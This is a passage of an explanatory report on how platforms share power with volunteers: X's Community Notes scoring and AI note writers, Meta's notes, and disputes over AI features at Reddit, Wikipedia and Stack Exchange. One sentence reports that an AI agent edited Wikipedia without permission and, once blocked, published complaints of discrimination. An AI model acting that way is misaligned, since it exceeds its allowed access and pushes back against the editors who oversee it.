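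Other changes have expanded moderators' powers. A comment they remove now also disappears from its author's profile, which used to require action by Reddit. They can also use Rules Hub, an optional tool in which a language model judges whether a post breaks the intent of a subreddit's rule. Moderators decide whether the tool deletes such posts or only flags them for review (Horne, 2026, *Reddit is letting AI decide when your post breaks the rules*). Reddit tested it in more than 700 communities and extended it to more in September 2026. If it works well, moderators will have less tedious work, but Reddit will also depend less on them, so a strike would be a weaker threat.

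The protesters' fears about the old website have partly come true. In October 2026 Reddit said it would soon limit the old version to logged-in users who had opened it in the previous six months, according to *Reddit Is Further Locking Itself Down* (Heer, 2026). Huffman again cited the need to stop bots from copying Reddit's data, and also cited a better experience for users and a stronger advertising business. Meanwhile, Reddit's own AI search summarises what its members have written.

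Reddit is also ending the free API access that it kept for moderators' bots in 2023. According to Releasebot's *Reddit Release Notes* (2026), Reddit stopped accepting new requests for public access on 31 October 2026, will start cutting off unregistered apps on 12 January 2027 and will end the remaining access in March. Bots will then have to run on Reddit's own Developer Platform. The company is offering developers money to help them move, and they had registered 14,000 apps by early October, according to *Reddit to halt public Data API access in March 2027* (Rijo, 2026). Many subreddits rely on bots that volunteers wrote years ago, and Reddit has asked moderators to get in touch if they don't know who maintains theirs.

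## Community Notes, where users' ratings decide what is shown

Community Notes lets users of X, formerly Twitter, add short corrections to posts they consider misleading. Other users rate each proposed note, and X shows it to everyone if people who usually disagree find it helpful. X's staff do not approve the notes, so users have a binding say over which notes appear. But X alone decides how the scoring works, who can take part and whether the programme continues. Since September 2025 it has also let AI accounts write notes, and by June 2026 the company's own AI was writing more than half of the notes the public saw.

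### From a proposed note to a visible one

X launched the programme in January 2021 as a small American pilot called Birdwatch, and had opened it to users worldwide by the second half of 2024. A note goes through four steps:

1. A contributor writes a short note on a post, usually with a link to a source. New contributors have to rate other people's notes for a while before they can write their own.
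2. Other contributors rate the note "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful" and pick reasons from a list.
3. An algorithm combines the ratings into a score. A note needs about ten ratings before it can appear.
4. X shows the note beneath the post if the score is high enough. Otherwise the note is either rejected or left waiting for more ratings. New ratings can change the outcome, so a visible note may disappear again.

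Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) write in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* that the programme has been based from the start on the idea that its users, not the company or an AI, decide which notes appear. They work on the programme, so this is the company's own commitment. The decision is narrow, because a note adds context and leaves the post up, but it still matters to whoever wrote the post. One study that Miller and colleagues cite found that reposts fell by 46% once a note was attached.

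Users also make this decision very often. Almost 41,000 of the notes written between September 2025 and March 2026 became visible, based on figures in *AI Writers on Community Notes* (Purnell, 2026), a study for the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. By comparison, Meta's Oversight Board issued 65 decisions in all of 2024.

### The scoring formula

If X counted votes, the side with more raters would win. It uses *bridging-based ranking* instead, a scoring method that favours items approved by people who usually disagree with one another. The algorithm treats a helpful rating as 1, a somewhat helpful one as 0.5 and an unhelpful one as 0, and predicts each rating like this:

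predicted rating = μ + i<sub>u</sub> + i<sub>n</sub> + f<sub>u</sub> × f<sub>n</sub>

- μ is the general mean, which reflects how readily raters as a whole call notes helpful.
- i<sub>u</sub> is the rater term, which is high for someone who rates generously.
- i<sub>n</sub> is the note term, which measures how helpful people find the note once the formula has allowed for everything else.
- f<sub>u</sub> and f<sub>n</sub> place the rater and the note on a single scale of viewpoints. Their product raises the prediction when the two are on the same side and lowers it when they are on opposite sides.

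The algorithm finds the set of all these values that predicts past ratings with the smallest error, without labels for who is on the left or the right. It also penalizes large values. Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs (2026) explain in *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* that this penalty is five times heavier on the mean, the rater term and the note term than on the viewpoint factors, so the algorithm attributes ratings to viewpoint as far as it can and credits the note only for approval that viewpoint doesn't explain. A note can appear if its note term is above about 0.40.

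Suppose 100 people rate each of two notes, and 90 of the 100 find each note helpful. The general mean is 0.4, no rater is unusually generous or harsh, and the viewpoint factor is −1 for raters on the left and +1 for raters on the right.

| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Raters on the left | 90, all of whom find it helpful | 50, of whom 45 find it helpful |
| Raters on the right | 10, none of whom finds it helpful | 50, of whom 45 find it helpful |
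| Overall approval | 90% | 90% |
| Viewpoint factor of the note | −0.5 | 0 |
| Note term | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Result | Stays hidden | Appears |

For note A, the formula predicts 0.4 + 0.1 + 0.5 = 1 for a rater on the left and 0.4 + 0.1 − 0.5 = 0 for one on the right, which matches the ratings exactly. Viewpoint explains nearly everything, so the note term is only 0.1. For note B, viewpoint explains nothing. The average rating on both sides is 0.9, and the note term has to make up the 0.5 that the general mean leaves over. (The example ignores the penalty, which would lower both note terms slightly without changing either result.)

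The real system runs several versions of this model and adds filters, including one that holds back notes whose early support comes mostly from one side.

Facebook's 30% quorum guarded against organised minorities, but no vote came close to it. Community Notes can reach a decision with about ten people, because it relies on disagreement among the raters rather than on their number. More supporters from one camp would not have helped note A. But either camp can block a note it dislikes, even if the note is true.

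### Few notes appear, and many appear late

Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, reported that the share of notes that X displayed fell from 13.1% in March 2024 to 8.2% in May 2025. A low share is partly to be expected from a strict threshold, since many proposed notes are wrong or unnecessary, but raters actively reject very few. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (Arjmandi-Lari, Mantzarlis and Stafford, 2025), since updated with data to June 2026, found that about 9% of notes written since the start of 2024 were visible, 87% were still waiting for more ratings, and under 4% had been rejected.

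Some of the waiting notes lack raters. According to Miller and colleagues, 54% had fewer than ten ratings in June 2026. Others have plenty of ratings but no agreement. *The trust-consensus paradox*, a study by de la Fuente, Doctor and Hohlfeld (2025) for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, reviewed the 25 proposed notes with the most votes. The researchers judged 11 to be accurate, necessary and in line with X's standards, but only two had appeared. The posts left without a note included false claims that the 2020 American presidential election was stolen. The sample is small and unusually contested, and the researchers relied on their own judgement, but the study shows how disagreement among raters can block a note.

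The notes that do appear seem to be accurate. Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues cite a study in which medical professionals checked 205 notes about COVID-19 and found 97% of them accurate.

Many notes appear too late to reach most readers. De la Fuente and colleagues found a median delay of 15.6 hours between a post and its visible note in the year to March 2025, while most people see a post in its first few hours. They also collected 50 popular posts, with 111 million views in total, that made false or harmful claims about Hurricanes Helene and Milton in 2024. Only 10% received a visible note, after a median of 46 hours. That median is very rough because it comes from about five notes, but the finding of low coverage is more reliable. Half of the other posts had at least one proposed note that never got enough helpful ratings.

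Raters cause only part of the delay. Purnell found that, among notes that received a verdict, the median wait after writing was about six hours, which suggests that much of the delay comes before anyone writes a note. Faster writers could therefore help, which is one of X's main reasons for bringing in AI.

### When visible notes disappear

Chuai and colleagues followed 43,782 notes that X displayed between December 2022 and June 2024. Of these, 13,202 (30.2%) later lost their helpful status and disappeared. Notes on political and health posts, and on posts by influential users, were more likely to disappear.

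To find out why, the researchers compared the ratings that notes received in 15-minute intervals before and after they appeared. They also grouped raters by how similar their past ratings were to those of the note's author. The number of ratings rose sharply once a note appeared, with more "helpful" ratings from people who usually agreed with the author and more "unhelpful" ratings from people who usually disagreed. The researchers estimate that the second group played a substantial part in the disappearances.

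Some of these notes probably deserved to go, because a larger audience can spot mistakes that the first few raters missed. But people also campaign against notes. De la Fuente and colleagues describe an influencer with more than 100,000 followers who claimed that Hurricane Milton was a "manufactured weather event" and urged followers to vote down the note on the post. Unhelpful ratings surged within an hour, and the note disappeared. Another prominent user, Jackson Hinkle, made 24 such appeals during 2024, and half of the posts involved no longer have a note. The researchers can't prove that the appeals caused the notes to disappear, since almost a third of visible notes disappear anyway.

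A contributor may therefore spend an hour on a note that never appears, or that disappears by the next day. Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues tested whether such contributors give up by comparing people whose first note scored just above the 0.40 threshold with people whose first note scored just below it. Notes this close to the threshold should be about equally good, so any difference in what their writers did next should come from publication itself. In 2025 the researchers reported that having a first note published made people 5% more likely to write another. Their updated analysis no longer supports a firm conclusion, because it estimates an increase of 9.6 percentage points with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 3.3 points to a rise of 23.5.

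Another hint comes from a brief failure in May 2025, when notes vanished from X altogether. The number of contributors dropped to 57% of its usual level, and some of those who carried on may not have noticed that anything was wrong.

Newer authors are leaving sooner. Of those who wrote their first note in the second half of 2023, 40% were still writing a year later, compared with 31% of those who started in the second half of 2024. A small group also does much of the work. Since 2024, the most productive 1% of authors have written 36% of all helpful notes.

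### AI accounts as authors

X admitted the first AI writer on 2 September 2025. Anyone can build one, but X first checks its 50 most recent trial notes. The links must work, the notes must not be abusive, and a model trained on past ratings must predict that people will find enough of them helpful. An AI account that passes may propose notes but may not rate them. X sets the account's daily limit using a score, which is its visible notes minus its rejected notes, divided by the total. An account that scores 10% can submit 50 notes a day, and one that scores 20% can submit 500.

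Purnell studied the first seven months, from September 2025 to March 2026. In that time 24 AI accounts wrote 31,464 notes, 7.4% of the total.

| | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all notes that became visible | 18.0% | 8.9% |
| Share of political notes that became visible | 15.8% | 5.7% |
| Share rated helpful, among notes that got a verdict | 88.8% | 68.5% |
| Ratings used for each visible note | 304 | 908 |
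| Share of unhelpful ratings that said no note was needed | 50.6% | 42.4% |

The AI accounts had some advantages unrelated to how well they write. They had passed X's tests, and X supplied them with lists of posts that users had already flagged as doubtful, while human contributors can write about any post. Still, raters who disliked an AI note were much less likely to call it argumentative or biased than raters who disliked a human one. A neutral tone should help a note win approval from both sides, which may explain some of the large gap on political posts. The AI accounts were worse at recognising when a post needed no correction, and some of them fact-checked jokes.

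Over those seven months AI accounts wrote 13.9% of visible notes. Their share then grew quickly. Indicator found that eight AI accounts wrote 50.3% of all visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026. It concluded that power over fact-checking on X was passing to "a tiny group of hobbyists and researchers". Keith Coleman, the X executive in charge of the programme, replied that people "clearly value notes from AI writers".

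Miller and colleagues report that one of those writers, X's own Community Writer, produced 41% of all proposed notes in June and 52% of the visible ones. It works through several accounts, so some of the eight that Indicator counted were probably X's. If so, control over the writing was even more concentrated than Indicator's count suggested, and X held much of it.

The Community Writer first predicts which posts are likely to end up with a helpful note. Two versions of Grok, the company's language model, then research those posts and draft notes. One version was trained further on what raters liked in the past. Other models discard drafts they predict will fail. After a note goes out, the system checks its ratings every minute and deletes the note if it seems unlikely to succeed, sometimes after only three ratings.

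This saves raters a lot of work. In June the Community Writer's notes received only 22% of all ratings, although they made up more than half of the visible notes. When it and another writer both proposed notes on the same post, it was first 60% of the time. In the year to September 2026, the number of notes becoming visible each day rose by 86%. X has partly solved the shortage of notes, which volunteers alone could not do.

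### What is left when people only rate

Every AI note, including those by the Community Writer, still needs the approval of human raters who usually disagree with each other. Users have also gained some influence over what the Community Writer writes, because it is trained on their past ratings and their requests help decide which posts it receives. A contributor who dislikes notes that sound like a lecture can rate them poorly, and the system will probably produce fewer of them.

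However, a writer trained to please raters learns what they approve of, which may differ from what is true. Judging by the COVID-19 study, notes that raters approve of are usually accurate, but that study covered notes from before AI writers arrived. Purnell measures success by the raters' verdicts, as do Miller and colleagues, so their figures cannot show whether AI notes are more or less accurate than human ones.

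Raters also have no say over a note that nobody writes. Similarly, Facebook's users could only accept or reject documents that the company had drafted. If the Community Writer systematically missed some kinds of falsehood, whether by accident or by design, nobody could tell from the ratings. Unlike Facebook's voters, though, users of Community Notes can write the missing note themselves. In June 2026, people had written all the proposed notes on 30% of the posts with a visible note.

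That remedy depends on people continuing to write. Another 42% of the posts with a visible note had attracted only AI proposals. Miller and colleagues take this as a sign that contributors were satisfied with the AI's work. It may equally mean that few people write a note once a decent one has been proposed, or that they have lost the habit of writing them. Purnell found no drop in the number of notes people proposed up to March 2026. But if the Community Writer's share in September was still 52%, the other writers, some of them also AI, were together producing about a tenth fewer visible notes than a year earlier.

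Since February 2026, X has let experienced contributors request a "collaborative note", which Grok drafts and then revises in response to ratings and written suggestions. De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026), in *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, analysed 19,146 versions of these notes on 10,600 posts. Grok was most likely to adopt factual corrections and added context, and rarely adopted subjective judgements about policy. Revision generally improved the notes, but they became visible less often than notes written by people or AI alone, largely because too few people rated them. Grok decides which suggestions to use, so they are advisory, but the ratings remain binding.

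### What X decides alone, and what outsiders can check

X sets the threshold, formula and filters for Community Notes. It also decides who may enrol, which tests an AI writer must pass and how many notes it may submit. X itself decided to admit AI writers, and it could end the programme without asking contributors. Indicator reports that X's owner, Elon Musk, has accused Community Notes of being "gamed by governments & legacy media". If he acted on that belief, the raters would have no formal way to stop him.

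They could at least see some of what he did. X publishes the scoring code and lets any registered user download the notes, the ratings and the history of each note's status. Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues used the code and data to recalculate the scores for notes written since 2024. They found no visible note with a final score below 0.40, so X appears to be following its own rule. Outsiders can seldom check Meta's answers to the Oversight Board as thoroughly.

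The checks take so much computing power that the researchers could not reconstruct how scores had changed over time. Contributors are also anonymous, so outsiders can't easily tell whether ten raters are ten independent people. Purnell could not identify the operators of the AI accounts, although the company has since published a list of the accounts its own writer uses.

Publishing the code also doesn't stop X from changing the rules. X could raise the threshold to 0.60 at any time, publish the new version and apply it faithfully. Far fewer notes would appear, though users' ratings would still decide which ones. The raters' power, like Reddit moderators' power to close a subreddit, depends on software that the company controls.

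Contributors' main leverage over X is their labour. About 605,000 people write or rate notes in a typical month, and no new note could appear without their ratings. AI writers have made people who only write notes easier to replace, but have made X more dependent on people who rate them. X would depend less on these raters if it let AI accounts rate notes too.

### Meta's version

In its January 2025 overhaul, Meta announced that community notes would replace its American fact-checkers. It built its version on X's published algorithm. Contributors must be over 18 and have an account more than six months old, and Meta admits them gradually and at random from a waiting list.

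The ratings bind Meta slightly less than they bind X, at least under the companies' written rules. Meta shows a note that reaches the threshold only if it judges that the note also complies with its content rules. Users cannot appeal against notes on their posts. A visible note doesn't reduce how widely the post spreads, whereas a fact-checker's "false" label often did.

Outsiders can also check much less of Meta's system than of X's. The Oversight Board's *Community Notes*, an opinion published in March 2026, says that Meta planned to release data comparable to X's but had so far given the Board only headline figures, in confidence. Meta had said publicly that about 6% of proposed notes appeared.

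In September 2026, Meta said it had 1.4 million contributors, who had produced more than 50,000 notes in a year and a half, and that over 200 million Americans had seen a note in July. Mündges (2026), in *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like*, points out that this is about one published note for every 28 contributors. He contrasts it with the 49 million pieces of content in the European Union that carried a fact-checking label in 2025. This comparison exaggerates the difference in human effort, because Meta's systems copy a fact-checker's label onto every matching post, while each note covers only one. But it does show how many more posts fact-checking reaches.

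Meta had asked the Board which countries it should leave out when it expanded the programme. The Board neither endorsed nor opposed expansion, but advised Meta to keep notes out of countries in crisis, in prolonged conflict or with persistent obstacles to internet access. It said Meta should show that its safeguards worked before introducing notes in countries with repressive governments or a history of large disinformation networks. Repressive governments might identify contributors and punish them.

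The Board also worried about the formula. X's version places everyone on a single scale of viewpoints, and Meta gave the Board no reason to think its own was different. In a country with several religious, ethnic and linguistic divisions, the scale might capture the wrong one. An expert told the Board that it could end up measuring support for a particular football star. Worse, two large groups that disagree about most things may share a prejudice against a small minority. Both would approve of a hostile note about that minority, and the algorithm would treat their shared prejudice as a sign of quality.

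The Board saw risks in AI writers as well, because models trained on similar data might crowd out minority views. Meta said it had no plans to allow AI writers. Its contributors may use AI to help with a note, but a person has to submit it.

To check how Meta applied this advice, the Board asked the company to report every six months on its criteria for choosing countries. Meta answered "implementing in part" in its *Community Notes PAO*. It said it would update the Board and discuss the format of the reports as the expansion developed.

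In September 2026 Meta announced tests of Community Notes in 16 Spanish-speaking countries in Latin America, including Venezuela and Nicaragua. Notes will stay hidden from the public during the tests, and fact-checkers will continue their work. The co-chairs of the Oversight Board (2026) acknowledged that they had recommended testing first. But they had not received the first report on Meta's criteria, and they wanted Meta to publish data on the American programme before it launched notes anywhere else. They also urged Meta not to treat notes as a replacement for fact-checking, partly because note writers often rely on fact-checkers' work.

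Meta had told the Board that notes and fact-checking served different purposes. But The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026) reported that Meta wants notes to become its standard way of adding context to misleading posts. Mündges observes that Meta has not said what test result would persuade it to keep professional fact-checkers in any of the 16 countries.

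## Volunteer communities that objected to AI features and policies

Volunteers who maintain Reddit, Wikipedia and Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, have objected to decisions about AI that the operators made without their agreement. In October 2025, Reddit moderators asked for a way to turn off an AI feature that was giving dangerous medical advice. Reddit changed where the feature appeared but did not let moderators turn it off. The Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that runs Wikipedia, suspended a trial of AI-written summaries in June 2025 after editors protested. Stack Exchange withdrew a policy on AI-written posts in August 2023 after a two-month strike. It was the only one of the three operators to accept new rules about how it makes such decisions.

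A *concession* is a change that an operator makes because people objected, and that it can reverse later. A *right* is something the community can insist on next time, because a law, a contract or an agreed procedure obliges the operator to respect it. If the operator announced the same thing again, volunteers with a right could point to the rule it was breaking, rather than having to start their protest again as they would with only a concession.

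### Reddit Answers in medical forums

Reddit Answers is a conversational search tool that answers questions using what people have posted on the site. In October 2025, Reddit's phone app was showing links to it, labelled "Related Answers", beside ordinary posts. 404 Media's *Reddit's AI Suggests Users Try Heroin* describes one that appeared in r/FamilyMedicine under the title "Approaches to pain management without opioids". It suggested kratom, a plant extract that can cause liver damage, seizures and addiction.

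A healthcare worker who tested Reddit Answers found that the first post it cited told people to stop their prescribed medicines and take high doses of kratom. When the worker asked about medical uses of heroin, one answer warned about addiction and linked to crisis services, but another led to a post whose author said heroin had saved their life. According to Engadget's *Moderators call for AI controls after Reddit Answers suggests heroin*, the tool also mixed sound and dangerous advice about fever in newborns.

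Moderators of other health forums joined the complaint. They could not turn the feature off or flag a bad answer, though they could have immediately deleted the same advice if a member had posted it. They also worried that readers would think the forum endorsed whatever appeared there. The healthcare worker asked Reddit to disable the feature in medical and mental-health forums or let their moderators opt out.

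Slashdot's *Reddit Mod Warns 'Do Not Trust' AI-Powered 'Reddit Answers'* (2025) reports that on about 16 October, the same week the moderator raised the problem, a Reddit employee announced changes to where the answers appeared. Reddit told 404 Media that it would no longer show Related Answers on "sensitive topics" beside posts, but did not tell Engadget which topics it meant. The moderators of r/FamilyMedicine kept a notice at the top of the forum urging members to disregard anything from Reddit Answers.

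Reddit does not appear to have added an opt-out since then, although Horne notes that moderators can choose whether to use the AI in Rules Hub. Reddit says that Answers leaves out content from private and NSFW communities. Moderators could once have kept their members' posts out of the tool by making their community private or marking it NSFW, but since 2024 most have needed Reddit's permission to change either setting.

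Reddit can reasonably argue against a switch, because many people search the site for a quick answer and a few unelected moderators would be deciding for all of a forum's readers. But a switch that only removed the links from one forum would barely affect those readers, since anyone who wanted an AI answer could still open Reddit Answers. The moderators had little leverage to get a switch beyond bad publicity and the option to stop work, and nobody organised a strike over this feature.

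### Superprotect

Wikipedia's editors had fought the Wikimedia Foundation over software long before it proposed any AI summaries. The Foundation runs the servers and develops the software, while volunteers write the articles, make the rules for them and elect administrators. Administrators' extra technical powers include editing some of the pages that configure the software, so they can sometimes switch off a feature that the Foundation has switched on. In September 2013 an administrator on the English Wikipedia made VisualEditor, a new editing tool, opt-in again because editors had agreed that it should be.

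The Wikimedia Foundation prepared for the next such dispute by creating "superprotect", a lock that allowed only its own staff to edit certain pages. The Signpost's *Wikimedia Foundation finances; Superprotect is gone* (2015), from a newspaper that Wikipedia's volunteers write, recounts that the Foundation introduced the lock on 10 August 2014 and used it the same day to stop an administrator on the German Wikipedia from disabling Media Viewer, a new way of displaying pictures.

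The administrator had gone further than the German editors wanted. One editor explained in a comment on the Signpost's report that they had voted to turn Media Viewer off by default but let anyone turn it on. The administrator had removed it for everybody. Later, while protesting against superprotect, the editors also recalled the administrator, who failed to win re-election.

Pete Forsyth, an editor who had once worked for the Foundation, wrote an open letter asking it to remove superprotect and to let each language edition decide whether Media Viewer was on by default. About 1,000 people signed, a record for Wikimedia's projects. Forsyth delivered the letter in September 2014, and the Foundation did not publicly acknowledge it for more than a year.

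The Foundation removed superprotect on 5 November 2015, and its executive director, Lila Tretikov, said it had set a "precedent of mistrust". Forsyth writes in The Signpost's *As one thousand of us requested, Superprotect has been removed* (2015) that only the leadership seemed to have changed in the meantime. The executive most closely associated with superprotect had left in April, and in June all three community-elected trustees had lost their seats to candidates who opposed it. Three seats out of ten could not force a decision, but they gave editors a way to punish the Foundation's leaders that volunteers at Reddit and Stack Exchange lack.

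Forsyth still declined to call the letter a success. He had made the second request because the Foundation could otherwise remove superprotect and then build "super-duper-protect". A manager gave some assurance about software settings on pages that administrators can edit, but the Foundation made no general promise to let communities decide which features they get, so the editors had won only a concession. They regained the technical ability to edit the locked pages, but that ability depends on software the Foundation controls.

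### AI summaries on Wikipedia

The Foundation had a good reason to try AI summaries. Much of Wikipedia is long and far too difficult for the average adult reader, according to *Simple Article Summaries*, the project's page on MediaWiki. Volunteers had written simpler versions by hand, as on the Simple English Wikipedia, but these exist in only a few languages. Editors who discussed the idea at a conference in August 2024 saw some potential in it and wanted control over any machine-generated text, preferably without much extra work at the start.

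The Foundation then ran two small tests. Eight people tried a prototype, liked it and highly trusted the summary. In December 2024 the Foundation offered summaries to readers who had installed a browser extension for trying new features. They opened 825 summaries in 10,198 page views (8%) and described the summary as useful in 75% of their 101 answers to a survey question.

These figures justify little more than another test. People who install an experimental extension are probably keener on new features than most readers, and the survey received only about one answer for every eight summaries opened. A reader can also find a summary useful without knowing it is wrong. Editors who later checked the summaries found inaccuracies and promotional wording, which makes the high level of trust in the first test more worrying than encouraging.

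On 2 June 2025 the Foundation announced a two-week trial of the summaries on the mobile site. A small percentage of readers would be able to opt in, and each summary would be labelled "unverified". The Foundation planned to survey editors that month on how they should check and correct summaries, so the trial could have begun before anyone had decided who would correct the mistakes.

The editors' response was overwhelmingly negative. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Pauses AI-Generated Summaries After Editor Backlash* quotes one who feared "immediate and irreversible harm to our readers and to our reputation". Others pointed out that every article already opens with a summary, which dozens of people may have worked on. *Happy 7 millionth!* (Soni, Robertsky and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Foundation put the project on hold after 11 days of discussion. According to *“Yuck”: Wikipedia pauses AI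 summaries after editor revolt*, one of its managers admitted that the Foundation should have opened the conversation better when it first raised the idea in March.

This took 11 days, compared with 14 months for superprotect, partly because the Foundation had much less to give up. It was pausing an experiment, not a product it had already released. It also needed the editors' help. A spokesperson quoted in Gizmodo's *Wikipedia tries to calm fury over new AI-generated summaries proposal* described the summaries as "machine-generated, but editor moderated", and editors who hated the feature were unlikely to volunteer their time to correct it. The memory of superprotect probably helped too, because the Foundation had already seen the consequences of overriding its volunteers.

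The project manager said the Foundation had no plans to introduce summaries without involving editors, and that any such feature would need a way for editors to moderate it. This promise is useful, but the Foundation made it unilaterally and could withdraw it without the editors' agreement.

### Wikipedia's rules in 2026

Editors have far more power over what goes into the articles. By the time of the summaries dispute they were already using AI tools to spot vandalism, and they have since added a series of limits on AI-written text. *The Wikimedia Foundation, Wikipedia, and Artificial Intelligence*, an overview of these rules, describes a ban on using language models to write new articles from scratch and a fast procedure for deleting articles with obvious traces of AI. In March 2026 Wikipedia also banned text from language models in existing articles. InternetUA's *Нема довіри. Вікіпедія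 не дозволить штучному інтелекту редагувати статті* (2026) reports two exceptions, which let people use AI to polish their own writing, provided it adds no material of its own, and to help with translation. Wikipedia later blocked an AI agent called TomWikiAssist for editing without permission, and the agent began publishing posts complaining of discrimination against AI.

Jimmy Wales, Wikipedia's co-founder and one of the Foundation's trustees, backed this approach in June 2026. He said Wikipedia would not let AI edit articles directly because its fabrications, though less common than before, were still "very, very bad" (Kitson, 2026, *Wikipedia won't let AI edit articles, co-founder says*). But he thought AI agents could alert editors to obscure news they would otherwise miss.

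The ban covers what contributors write in articles but doesn't clearly cover a summary that the Foundation's software displays above an article, so the Foundation could probably propose the feature again without breaking the rule. It doesn't appear to have done so. In its April 2025 AI strategy, quoted in ACS's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles*, the Foundation said it would not replace human-curated knowledge with AI, but it could add a summary without replacing the article.

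The Foundation has more reason to experiment than it had in 2025. MediaWiki's *Reader Experiments* explains that people used to find Wikipedia through searches and some became editors, but chatbots and social media have made that flow of readers less certain. InternetUA reports an 8% fall in human traffic, which Wales called significant but not catastrophic. If fewer readers mean fewer new editors, current editors also have a stake in solving this problem.

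### The strike at Stack Exchange

Stack Exchange runs 173 sites where people answer one another's questions. The largest is Stack Overflow, for programmers. As others vote for their contributions, members gain powers such as closing or deleting posts. They also elect a small number of moderators. Formally, this gives them a larger role than Reddit's members have.

*AI Didn't Start the Fire* (Wu, Ajmani and colleagues, 2025), a study of 2,070 messages and 14 interviews, found that the strike began with a policy on AI but had older causes. In 2019 the company had dismissed a well-known volunteer moderator, Monica, without warning or a clear explanation, and several others resigned in protest. Interviewees also complained of vague announcements and changes made without consultation. One former moderator thought the same argument about AI would not have caused a strike in 2015, when people still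 trusted the company. The interviewees were mostly long-standing members, so their views can't be taken as those of people who visit once to find an answer.

After ChatGPT's release in late 2022, moderators noticed a surge of poor AI-written answers and banned them. On 29 May 2023 the company privately told moderators to stop acting on reports of suspected AI posts. The next day it published a policy that conflicted with the private instruction. Moderators organised on a private chat server and launched a public strike letter on 5 June. Two days later the chief executive pushed to end the "data dump", a free public copy of everything on the sites, which gave the strikers another grievance.

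The volunteers wanted the company to withdraw the policy and let them enforce the ban. They also wanted the data to stay free and the company to consult them before major changes. In the meantime they stopped moderating, and their spam detector went offline. Spam and unanswered reports piled up. The mathematics site ran for about four weeks with almost no moderation, and its backlog passed 500 reports.

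The company's case deserves more weight than the strikers gave it. Philippe Beaudette, its vice-president for community, said in IT Brew's *Stack Overflow moderators strike after being told to let the ChatGPT flow* (2023) that tools for detecting ChatGPT had an "alarmingly high rate of false positives". Moderators using them had suspended newcomers who had written their own questions and answers. Beaudette also said that only 22% of moderators were on strike. Mithical, a striker, replied that these 127 people made up most or all of the most active moderation teams. Both may be right, since a fifth of the moderators could do most of the work.

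The negotiations showed that the company's worry was partly justified and that the company shared the blame. Moderators had been telling suspended users to complain to staff, assuming that staff would investigate. But the company's internal guidance was that staff should almost never ask moderators why they had acted, and staff normally upheld the decision. A newcomer whom a moderator had wrongly suspended therefore had no effective way to appeal.

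### What the moderators won

The strikers elected three negotiators, who met three of the company's on a chat server that neither side fully controlled. They published an agreement on 2 August, 58 days after the strike letter. Its main terms were:

- Moderators could again remove suspected AI posts, on the basis of one strong sign or several weaker ones. Company staff had to approve each sign that moderators wanted to add to the list.
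- The company would keep the data dump and related services free for the community.
- Moderators would have at least seven business days to comment on any binding policy for the whole network before it took effect, and the company would have to publish the policy.
- Staff could no longer order moderators to act against users without a public policy that supported the order.
- Moderators could vote on whether the company had broken its agreement with them. If they found that it had, the company would have to undo what it had done and apologise in public.

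A few days later Stack Exchange formally rescinded the old policy, which Beaudette called "obviously flawed". The new policy was interim, and a group of moderators, staff and other users would work out a permanent one. The list of signs stayed secret because moderators had voted to keep it from people who might try to evade it. Secrecy is sensible for catching spammers, but it also keeps innocent users from seeing what counted against them. The agreement did help such users in other ways, since staff would now look into complaints properly and anyone pasting text into an answer would see a warning about the ban on AI content. Many suspended users hadn't known about the ban.

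Permission to remove AI posts was a concession, because the company could change that policy again. The seven-day review gave moderators a right to be heard, but the company did not have to follow their advice.

The moderators' vote on whether the company had broken the agreement came closest to making it binding. The draft required 20% of moderators to vote and 90% of the voters to agree. With 541 moderators, about 108 would have to vote, fewer than the 127 who had joined the strike, so this quorum was achievable, unlike Facebook's. The 90% majority would be harder to reach. Even if the vote passed, the company would have to penalize itself, and no outside body could compel it to. It could also amend its agreement with the moderators after 30 days of consultation.

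### Whether the settlement held

The ban on AI posts took effect again immediately. Each striker decided individually whether to return, but DevClass reported that moderation seemed to be back to normal. A later study, *Reshaping platform governmentality*, concludes that the strike and the negotiations changed how the company controlled its moderators.

The promise about data ran into trouble almost immediately. DevClass reports that the company wanted AI developers to pay for access, while some members objected that the sites' Creative Commons licence lets anyone reuse the posts if they give credit. From August 2023, some contributors moved to rival sites, such as Codidact and TopAnswers, and others made their own archives of the data. They evidently did not want to rely on the company's word. More than two years after the settlement, Wu and colleagues were still recommending that platforms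 adopt binding commitments to their communities, which suggests they did not think the settlement had solved the problem.

The company may have given way more readily on moderation than on data for financial reasons. Letting moderators delete suspect answers cost it little, but AI developers might pay well for the data. Reddit made a similar choice in 2023, when it kept its charges for data access.

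The archive also affects how easily contributors can leave. The licence lets them copy the posts, and the data dump makes copying practical. A company that restricts the dump therefore makes leaving harder, as well as raising the price for AI developers. In *AI Didn't Start the Fire*, Community Data Science's summary of the research, Wu argues that users' practical ability to leave can restrain a platform.

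One site on the network, MathOverflow, has this protection in a contract. The site, which is for research mathematicians, ran independently for four years before it joined Stack Exchange in 2013. A separate non-profit owns its name, and the agreement lets the site leave at any time with its web address and all its data, though it would then have to find the money and staff to operate. Stack Exchange cannot remove this right by changing a policy, and the mathematicians can use it without going on strike.

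### Four disputes compared

| Dispute | Setting | Leverage | Time to a response | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit Answers, 2025 | AI answers beside posts | Bad publicity | Less than a week | Concession: Reddit removed answers on some topics but added no switch |
| Superprotect, 2014–15 | Who can edit pages that configure Wikipedia's software | An open letter and votes for three trustees | 14 months from the letter | Concession: the Foundation removed the lock |
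| AI summaries, 2025 | AI text above Wikipedia articles | Editors' labour, which the feature needed | Up to 11 days | Concession: the Foundation paused the trial |
| Stack Exchange, 2023 | Whether moderators may remove suspected AI posts | Withheld moderation and spam control | 58 days to a settlement | Concession on AI posts, and a right to a hearing before new policies |

Reddit responded fastest and gave its volunteers the least. It could end most of the bad publicity by moving some links, without giving up control of the feature. Stack Exchange faced a backlog that grew every day, so it had a reason to negotiate over its future conduct. Four disputes are too few to prove a pattern, but an operator that can settle a complaint with a small fix has little reason to offer a rule as well.

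### Readers who took no part

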